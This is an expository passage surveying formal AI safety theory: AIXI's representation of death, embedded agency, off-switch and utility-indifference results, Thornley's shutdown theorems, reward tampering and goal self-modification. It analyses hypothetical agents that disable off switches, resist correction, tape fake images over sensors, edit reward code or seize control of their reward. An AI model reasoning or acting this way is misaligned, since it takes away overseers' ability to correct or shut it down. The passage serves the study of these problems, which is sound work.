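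This would probably deal with the anvil itself, if the engineers' early tests were harmless and covered the right parts. But the agent would still treat its processor as something that interferes with its choices rather than as the thing that computes them. It is therefore less clear how the agent would evaluate a faster processor, which changes the quality of its choices.

### Death as missing probability

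Another reply is that AIXI already has a way to represent death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from a technical oddity. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

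L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ξ(e | h, a)

If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, and no other percept is possible, the agent dies with probability 0.1.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. A dead agent receives no more percepts, which adds nothing to the sum that defines value, just as an endless series of zero rewards would add nothing. An agent can therefore take death into account even though no part of it is labelled "death", and designers who looked for such a part might not find one.

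Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can when death counts as zero reward. If two ways of living give rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 per step, death is the worst option. If the designers subtract 1 from each, the rewards become −0.8 and −0.2, and death, still at zero, becomes the best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and seek it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

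AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, also lowers its estimate of the risk of death as it survives, even if the risk hasn't changed. Two hypotheses might predict the same percepts, except that one gives a 10% chance of death at each step and the other gives none. Each step the agent survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, leaving 12% of the original relative weight after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Only death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes falls to zero, whatever the true risk is.

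AIXI's estimate of the chance that an action would kill it need not fall if it never takes that action. If AIXI always stays away from a cliff, it receives the same percepts whether the jump is fatal or safe, so the relative weights of those two possible worlds don't change, and AIXI can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

These results counter the claim that AIXI cannot represent the end of its own experience, but they don't show that it would expect an anvil to cause that end. Bensinger had argued that a program that halts is always longer than one that keeps running, and by the survival theorem, living through danger only makes the fatal hypothesis seem less likely to AIXI. The cliff example shows how AIXI could keep a correct belief about a fatal action, but not how it would acquire one. Martin and colleagues also caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

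### Embedded agency and the cost of self-knowledge

Demski and Garrabrant's wider research agenda starts from the assumption behind the anvil problem, that the agent is separate from its world. An embedded agent is a small part of its environment, has no fixed input and output channels, and can reason about and improve itself. They divide the resulting difficulties into four overlapping areas.

| Area | What existing theory lacks |
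|---|---|
| Decision theory | A way to compare actions when the agent's choice is one more fact about the world |
| Embedded world-models | A way to reason well about a world too large to fit inside the agent |
| Robust delegation | Grounds for trusting a more intelligent successor, including an improved version of the agent |
| Subsystem alignment | A way to stop parts of the agent from working towards other goals |

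In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares restates the problem of learning so that the agent has to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. AIXI, by contrast, only has to infer a source of percepts.

Self-knowledge creates a separate problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own source code, cares only about money, and searches for a proof of how much it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the five pays more, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to take the ten.

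Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the ten.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
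4. A result called Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

Each step is valid, and more thinking doesn't help. Agents that use probabilities have a milder form of the same problem. An agent that is certain it will not take the ten gives that action zero probability, so calculating what would follow from it means dividing zero by zero. AIXI avoids this problem because its actions come from outside its model, so it can try out each one without contradicting its beliefs. A theory that puts the agent inside its world needs another way to evaluate possible actions. A better self-model does not necessarily make an agent better at anything, including planned tampering, if it lacks a sound method for considering what it might do instead.

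### Agents that the environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes furthest in removing the boundary between agent and environment, which it does in two stages. The first is a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes the code to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run, which might be the same, improved or damaged. An external machine with unlimited computing power still runs it. The second stage is a space-time-embedded agent. Here the environment also runs the code, so the agent can have only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

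The value of such an agent is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's memory at time t, and the sum runs over all possible contents. ρ is a probability distribution over what the world will do, u is the score for the history, and γₜ is the weight given to the score at time t. The formula has no term for actions, because the world computes whatever the agent does. The only free choice is π₁, the initial program, which the designers pick from all programs up to a certain length.

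Orseau and Ring give an example in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern within it is its "heart". The score is 1 for each step that the heart survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact for longest, perhaps by learning to dodge. The program need not contain any representation of the score. An agent can therefore protect itself because the designers' criterion selected for that behavior, even if its program doesn't contain self-protection as a goal.

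This model can express nearly everything that AIXI cannot, such as damage to code, upgrades, and agents that drift away from their original cells. But once the agent and the world start to interact, there may be no clear boundary between them. An environment that can read an agent's code can also give that agent nothing and reward all others, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. The formula ranks initial programs but does not specify how a good one would reason. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

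### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

A less drastic repair is to enlarge AIXI's list of hypotheses until it includes worlds that contain agents like AIXI. The obstacle is self-reference, because if a program predicts its own output and then does the opposite, any definite prediction of its output is wrong.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets programs reason about their own outputs without contradiction. It answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the oracle itself. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program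 outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle's random answers are consistent with what the program does.

A reflective oracle makes possible a version of AIXI that is no more powerful than the environments it considers, so it can learn to predict its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. A computer can also approximate a reflective oracle better and better if it runs for long enough, which makes the oracle easier to compute than anyone has shown ordinary AIXI to be. But there is more than one reflective oracle, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so the theory does not explain how it would regard an upgrade that makes it think faster.

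Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a model of the agent's own behaviour to AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as predicting its future behaviour instead of planning over all future action sequences. It looks only one step ahead and values each action by what it expects to do afterwards. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for getting through a corridor, and its record suggests that it steers badly and gets stuck 30% of the time. Self-AIXI values the corridor at 7, whereas AIXI values it at 10 because it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI could also expect to act badly after a hardware fault, if it had seen its behaviour change after similar faults.

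Catt and colleagues' original proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI assumed that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that they had not constructed any set of policies for which this holds, and supplies one using a reflective oracle. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has the agent act at random with a small probability ε. With this change, it can be proved without the unjustified assumptions that the agent becomes nearly optimal.

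Random exploration is a poor remedy for an agent that might drop an anvil on itself, because a random action can be the fatal one. If 1% of the agent's actions are random and one in ten of the available actions is fatal, it has a 0.001 probability of being destroyed at each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then about 37%, even if it never chooses a fatal action deliberately.

Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It gives each combination of policy and environment a starting weight equal to the policy's weight times the environment's weight, so it initially treats the two as independent. A failing power supply might make the robot's choices erratic and dim its camera image at the same time, but an agent that treats its policy and environment as independent has to explain the two effects separately.

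### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses must each explain its own actions as well as its percepts. Hutter had raised the idea years earlier in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which suggests treating the agent's actions as random variables too. Each hypothesis in Joint AIXI is a program that generates the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the history and uses a mixture of these programs to predict the next percept. Like AIXI, it then chooses actions that maximize expected reward.

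Because joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict the agent's own actions, considering an action changes its beliefs about the world. Suppose it has two hypotheses with equal weight. Under the first, the agent will turn left with probability 0.9 and the floor is sound. Under the second, it will turn left with probability 0.1 and the floor is rotten. When joint AIXI considers turning left, the weight of the sound-floor hypothesis rises to 0.9. In ordinary AIXI, both weights would stay at 0.5, because its hypotheses don't predict actions. Joint AIXI's reasoning resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Treating the choice as evidence about the floor is reasonable if the same facts influence both, and wishful thinking otherwise.

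Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter test it on about the simplest environment possible. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward:

eₜ = aₜ

Ordinary AIXI is certain to learn this. The copying program is on its list with some fixed weight c, so the probability that AIXI gives to the full sequence of correct percepts can never drop below c. This limits how many poor predictions AIXI can make. If c were 1/1,000, AIXI could give the correct digit a probability of one half at most nine times, because ten halvings would bring the probability of the full sequence below 1/1,000.

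Joint AIXI has no such protection, because its hypotheses must also account for the actions. A program that copies perfectly but guesses the actions at random loses half its weight at every step, and programs that happen to fit the actions better can overtake it. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to zero over time. On that sequence, joint AIXI never reliably learns that the environment copies, although a person would notice within a few steps.

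The positive result comes from normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next digits so that they add up to 1:

p′(correct) = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong)]

With this change, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 for any sequence of actions in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, as long as the percepts never stop. Suppose joint AIXI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Normalisation raises the probability of the correct digit to 0.998.

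Together, the two theorems show that the unnormalised agent's mistake in the copying environment is to keep giving too much probability to no digit coming. If normalisation is enough to fix the predictions, the agent can't be giving much probability to the wrong digit. In Martin and colleagues' interpretation, this means the agent goes on expecting to die in a world that only echoes its actions. Normalisation fixes this by removing the probability missing from the digits, which also removes the agent's built-in way of representing death. An engineer who wanted both accurate predictions and a representation of death would have to add death back as an ordinary percept with its own reward.

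Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave. In the negative result, an adversary picks the actions, and no computer program could generate the harmful sequence. Joint AIXI picks its own actions to maximise reward, and in the copying environment it might send 1 every time and learn the rule at once. Wyeth and Hutter chose the worst case because joint AIXI's actions do not follow the probabilities it assigns to them, so the usual guarantees do not apply.

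The positive result covers any sequence of actions, including the agent's own, but it shows only that predictions along the actual history eventually become accurate. It gives no rate, and Wyeth and Hutter expect that it does not extend to environments with randomness, though this is still an open problem. Good behaviour also depends on accurate predictions about actions the agent does not take. An agent could predict its percepts perfectly forever while holding a false belief that keeps it from trying something better. The theorem also assumes that percepts never stop, so it does not cover cases where the agent is destroyed, such as by a falling anvil.

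### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine joint prediction with reflective oracles. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its learning process, its surroundings and any other agents. The oracle allows the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. When this condition holds, the agent's predictions of its percepts and actions converge on the correct probabilities, even if the world changes as other agents learn. This removes the mismatch that forced Wyeth and Hutter to assume an adversary.

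The main application is to groups of agents. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Under standard game theory, each agent should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An embedded agent may instead treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. If it believes they will choose alike with probability p, its expected score is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs follow from a preference for simple hypotheses, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

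A universe of this kind could in principle also describe a processor and what an anvil would do to it. But the theory's guarantees cover prediction, and an agent that has never seen a processor fail has little evidence for predicting such a failure. The agent also still needs a reflective oracle and unlimited computing power.

### From unbounded agents to trained networks

Unlike AIXI, trained networks have limited memory and data, and they don't search every program or pick the best possible plan. A theorem about AIXI therefore can't predict how often a real system would damage its hardware or protect its off switch. Formal models are more useful for finding problems that would remain even with unlimited computing power, since those problems come from how the designers set up the learning.

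A system that learns only from its own uninterrupted experience has no examples of what ends it, and a bigger network would not supply them. It can get such examples from data about other systems. A robot could learn from the records of robots that fell, and a language model has been trained on many descriptions of computers being switched off, though it may or may not apply them to itself. The choice of zero also matters in practice, because reinforcement learning programs commonly count the reward after an episode ends as zero. If every step gives a negative reward, ending the episode early can give the highest total, even if the agent has no model of what ending involves.

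The Cartesian assumption applies less directly to learned agents. Many robots plan with a world model that takes their actions as free inputs, as AIXI's programs do, so the model may be unable to represent that damage to the processor would change how the robot chooses. Language models are closer to joint AIXI, because they learn to predict text that contains both what an agent does and what happens next. Meulemans and colleagues propose their embedded agents as a theoretical model of AI agents built on such predictive models. They also point out that developers usually treat the predictive model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to past rewards without using the model to predict the future. After that training, a network may no longer predict its own behaviour accurately, and none of the convergence theorems would apply to it.

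## When knowing its own machinery gives an agent a reason to tamper

Adding one fact to an agent's self-model can give the agent a reason to disable its off switch, even if its goal stays the same. A calculation with the cleaning robot shows how.

### What an off switch costs a robot

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each hour of cleaning and has 10 hours to work. After the first hour, a person presses its off switch with probability 0.5. If that happens, the robot earns nothing more. The robot can disable the switch beforehand, but this takes an hour of cleaning time, so it loses 1 point. It chooses the option with the higher expected total.

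| Robot | Expected points if it leaves the switch alone | Expected points if it disables the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch in its model | 10 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
| Switch in its model | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 | 9 | Disables it |
| Switch in its model, and a press pays the 9 lost points | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 9 | Leaves it alone |

The first robot is wrong about its expected score, which is actually 5.5 points. In its model, disabling the switch only wastes a point. The second robot has the same goal but a more accurate model. If the probability of a press is p, disabling the switch saves 9p points on average and uses up 1, so it raises the robot's expected score whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot can have a reason to disable its switch even if nobody built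 in a drive to survive.

### Paying for the lost hours

The payment to the third robot is an example of utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an example in which nobody fully understands an AI's goals and a person keeps a finger on a detonator that would destroy it. An AI planning to turn against people would normally take control of the detonator first. If it valued being destroyed exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

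The correction applies to every future in which the press happens:

v = u − U(press) + U(no press)

Here u is the original score of that future, and the two U terms are the average scores with and without the press, given the same history up to that moment. For the cleaning robot, v is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10. The designers can make this correction without understanding u, as long as they can edit u.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that an agent will give up some reward to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause it if that reward is too high. With the numbers above, the cleaning robot still disables its switch if the shutdown reward is below 7 points. If it could also give up 1 point to make a press certain, perhaps by flooding the kitchen, it would do so for any shutdown reward above 11. Between 7 and 11, interfering would lose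 it more points than it gained. Only a shutdown reward of exactly 9 removes the incentive to interfere no matter how few points the robot must give up to do it.

The main objection is that an agent indifferent to the press is also indifferent to whether the switch works. If a wire comes loose and fixing it loses the robot a tenth of a point, the compensated robot expects 10 points if it leaves the switch broken and 9.9 if it repairs it. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction. They require such an agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and to build only agents that also accept correction. *Human Control* (2023) describes a variant, causal indifference, that gives an agent an incentive to be ready for shutdown instructions and to avoid building agents that would resist them.

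Designers can also calculate the payment at the wrong point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that pays an agent what it would have expected to earn, calculated when the agent is already within reach of the button. That agent may still gain by staying out of reach, or by turning itself into an agent without a button.

Even a correct compensatory reward may not last. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that an agent has no reason to preserve the code for this reward, because it expects to neither gain nor lose anything by deleting it. They suggest making the reward slightly too large so that the arrangement is more stable. By the theorem of Soares and colleagues, the excess gives the agent some incentive to cause the press, though a small excess would rarely make doing so worthwhile.

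### When a press carries information

In the calculation above, the press was random, like a power cut. But a person usually has a reason for pressing a switch, and an agent might benefit from learning that reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what the person values. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

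*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. As far as the assistant knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice agrees only if the booking would benefit her. There is a 60% chance that she agrees, with an average benefit of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. It is worth 8 more than booking at once because it avoids a 40% chance of a harm that averages 20.

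Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting for the person to decide whether to switch it off. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to its action being helpful and some to its being harmful. A robot with a complete model of its switch would then have a reason to keep the switch, because it lets the person correct the robot's mistakes. The robot has no such reason if it models presses of the switch as random, because a press would give it no information about the action.

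People are not perfectly rational, so the paper also derives the incentive to wait when they make mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, and erratic decisions weaken it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions.

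Neth's main objection is that the proof requires an agent that is certain to receive the person's answer correctly and to update its beliefs correctly. Suppose the assistant is more confident about the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking 40.5. A 2% chance of mishearing the answer would lower the value of asking to about 39.7, so the assistant would book without asking.

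Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably recognise that it is a physical system and that its updating can go wrong. If there is any chance of such a failure, however small, then in some situations the agent does better by refusing free information. Better self-knowledge can therefore weaken the guarantee that the agent will defer.

The agent may also know things the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to private information and finds that an AI may defer less when the person is better informed. Private information about its own machinery could also affect whether an agent defers. If a cleaning robot can tell that the smoke from its motor is only burning dust, it might expect even a sensible person to switch it off unnecessarily.

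The robot may also have sources of information other than a person pressing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about a goal does not help if the designers have described the goal badly. Their example is an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only how to produce it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

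The first calculation and the off-switch game therefore reach different results because the agent models the person differently in each. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent resists when it treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The results of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximise an expected score. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, whose preferences need only meet certain conditions.

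1. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The conditions include thinking at least one step ahead, preferring better chances of better outcomes, and being indifferent to button manipulation in itself.
2. An agent that distinguishes well between outcomes will usually have a preference about the button. This requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them equally.
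3. A patient agent will give up some of its goal now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers facts. A run is short if someone presses the button and long otherwise, and the agent finds between zero and five facts in it, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Among runs of the same length, the agent prefers more facts. So if it values three facts in a short run exactly as much as two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore equal at most one long run in value, so the agent can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

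The third theorem shows how much such an agent might sacrifice. A reasonably patient fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it places no value on merely running for an extra step, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

The theorems' main weakness as predictions is that a real agent may not meet all their conditions. Thornley presents them partly as a guide to which condition designers might break, such as completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences could have no preference between a short run and a long run, even after someone adds a fact to the long one. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It is still unclear whether training could instil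 that pattern in a capable agent.

Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike interfering with its button would be enough, although it looks simpler. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn not to block it but still use decoy buttons, misleading arguments or copies of itself that have no button.

### The reward function as a target

Agents can have similar reasons to alter their reward channel. Everitt and colleagues look for these reasons with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it makes that decision. Changing something can serve the agent's goal only if the thing changed lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

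The cleaning robot's decision can affect its reward along two paths, one through the state of the floor and the other through the counter's code. The designers want the robot to use only the first path.

A small grid world makes the problem concrete. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want only diamonds there. The reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

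where D and K are settings that can each be −1 or +1. By mistake, the settings initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent passes a square that represents a person, the person corrects them. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings itself. The table shows the best behaviour for three kinds of agent, with rewards per step calculated for a grid with one diamond and two rocks.

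| How the agent scores the future | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever function will be installed then | Sets both settings to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| By its present function, predicting how a change would affect its later choices | Avoids the person and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its present function, ignoring any effect on its later choices | Does not avoid the person, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

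The first agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which scores each future state Sₜ by the function Θₜ installed at that time. The other two maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where k is the time they decide. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the second kind of scoring for a program that could rewrite any of its own code. A cleaning robot that used it would gain nothing by making its counter return a million points, because its present counter would score that future by the floor, which would still be dirty.

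An agent that scores outcomes by its present reward function still has an incentive to protect that function. If the function changed, the agent would later make different choices, which would usually score worse by the present one. In the diagram, this incentive follows the path from the decision through the next reward function to a later decision, and then to the reward. The second agent in the table therefore resists correction, and by the designers' intended measure it does even worse than the agent that tampers. The second agent has a more complete self-model than the third, because it predicts how a changed reward function would alter its own behaviour.

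The third agent lacks this incentive, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues report earlier analyses suggesting that some common learning algorithms also differ in how they treat changes to the reward function. Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available actions will follow, may naturally ignore them. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually goes on to do, may naturally take them into account.

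These conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function. If others can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the function or people's reactions to it reveal something about the world, an agent that takes changes to the function into account might alter it to see what happens.

### Fooling an intact counter

An agent scored by the present reward function can still feed that function false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four nearby squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

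When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the fakes also make it harder for the agent to see where it is going. If the cleaning robot's counter had its own camera, the robot could cover that lens and still navigate normally, so it would have a stronger incentive to tamper.

Bill Hibbard suggested rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Under this scheme, an agent with an accurate model of its own sensors gains less from tampering, because a robot that has taped a picture of a clean floor over its lens can still believe that the floor is dirty. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. An agent that predicts how changes will affect its later choices may also resist updates to its world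 model, because a new model might encode the same beliefs differently.

### Would an advanced agent take over its reward?

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward even if the designers had measured the right thing. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

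The agent could gain far more from the test than it could lose. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the maximum is 1, and 1,000 steps remain. If the agent considers both hypotheses equally likely, it sees a 50% chance that a paper showing 1 would raise its reward by 0.4 at every step, or 400 points in total. Its expected gain is therefore about 200 points, and running the test would lose it at most one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the agent would then use more and more resources to make sure nobody could ever remove the paper, which could be catastrophic for people.

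The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis, and can test the two hypotheses with little to lose. It also assumes that an agent with enough possible actions can find a way to control its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced one could defeat people who tried to stop it. The conclusion might not apply to designs that violate one of these assumptions. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead has little use for a lasting takeover. An agent also has more to lose from the test if it expects people to notice and shut it down.

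A more basic objection is that a trained system may not pursue reward at all. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward mainly determines how training changes a network. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not represent the reward itself. Training could leave a cleaning robot disposed to clean dirty floors but not to raise its counter. People, too, can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and avoid it because they value other things. Neth raises a related doubt about whether these models apply, since nothing in the transformer, the network design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

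This objection weakens the case for reward tampering more than the case for switch tampering. A robot whose goal is clean floors gains nothing by editing its counter, but it would still lose nine hours of cleaning if someone pressed the switch. The objection also doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since training can strengthen computations that track reward if they lead to higher scores. Only experiments with trained agents can settle how often that happens.

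### Changing the goal itself

An agent that can edit its own code may be able to replace its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command instead of a move, and one command replaces its goal with a function that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether the agent enters that command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

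| How the agent judges futures | Attitude to changing its goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | Favours an easier goal | Acts only to keep itself running |
| By its present goal, ignoring the effects of self-modification | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| By its present goal, predicting those effects | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Suppose each later score counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. A constant score of 1 is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and honest chess with an average score of 0.6 is worth 6. An agent that judges each future by the goal it would have then enters the command. An agent that judges by its present goal, and predicts the effects of the change, expects its successor to have no reason to play well. If that successor would average only 0.1 by the present goal, entering the command is worth 1, so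 the agent keeps playing chess.

The 2016 paper proves that if an agent of this last kind starts out optimal, each later version will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. But it doesn't cover the reward channel, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports whether it has won.

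Designers also would not always want an agent to keep its original goal. If they specified it wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended the goal to change as the agent learned, the agent might turn off its own learning. It might also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score.

The proof assumes that the agent already knows what every self-modification would do. A real agent would have to learn this, and its self-model might be wrong. An agent of the third kind with a poor self-model could still make itself worse while predicting an improvement.

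### The case for and against keeping an agent ignorant

The cleaning robot whose model didn't include the switch left the switch alone, which suggests that designers could make agents safer by keeping them ignorant of their hardware. Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of an agent that is easy to shut down. It doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't stop them if it did.

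Designers can get a similar effect without withholding information. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists building agents that behave as if shutdown or software modification were certain not to happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that acting as if an event were impossible leads to the same behaviour as receiving a fixed reward whenever it happens. In their example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that gets the same reward on heads whatever it bets will do so too, because its bet only matters to it if the coin lands tails.

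The theorem requires an event whose probability the agent cannot influence, so it does not apply to a press that the robot can prevent. Armstrong's 2010 proposal meets this requirement by having a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, determine whether the explosives go off. The AI can know all about the explosives and still act as if the measurement will never trigger them.

An agent that is generally ignorant of its substrate may instead damage itself. In the 2016 analysis, an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent between keeping its code intact and ruining it, so it may do either. One example is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The anvil argument about AIXI is an extreme version of the same problem. A cleaning robot whose model leaves out its wiring might take a short cut through a puddle and short-circuit itself.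 An ignorant agent can still learn to tamper by trial and error.

An agent may not stay ignorant of its off switch, either. A robot that predicts 10 points a day but averages 5.5 has a large prediction error, and learning that the switch exists would reduce it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues expect agents to become more likely to discover ways to modify themselves as they become more generally intelligent. Language models start out less ignorant, because their training text describes off switches and the computers that language models run on.

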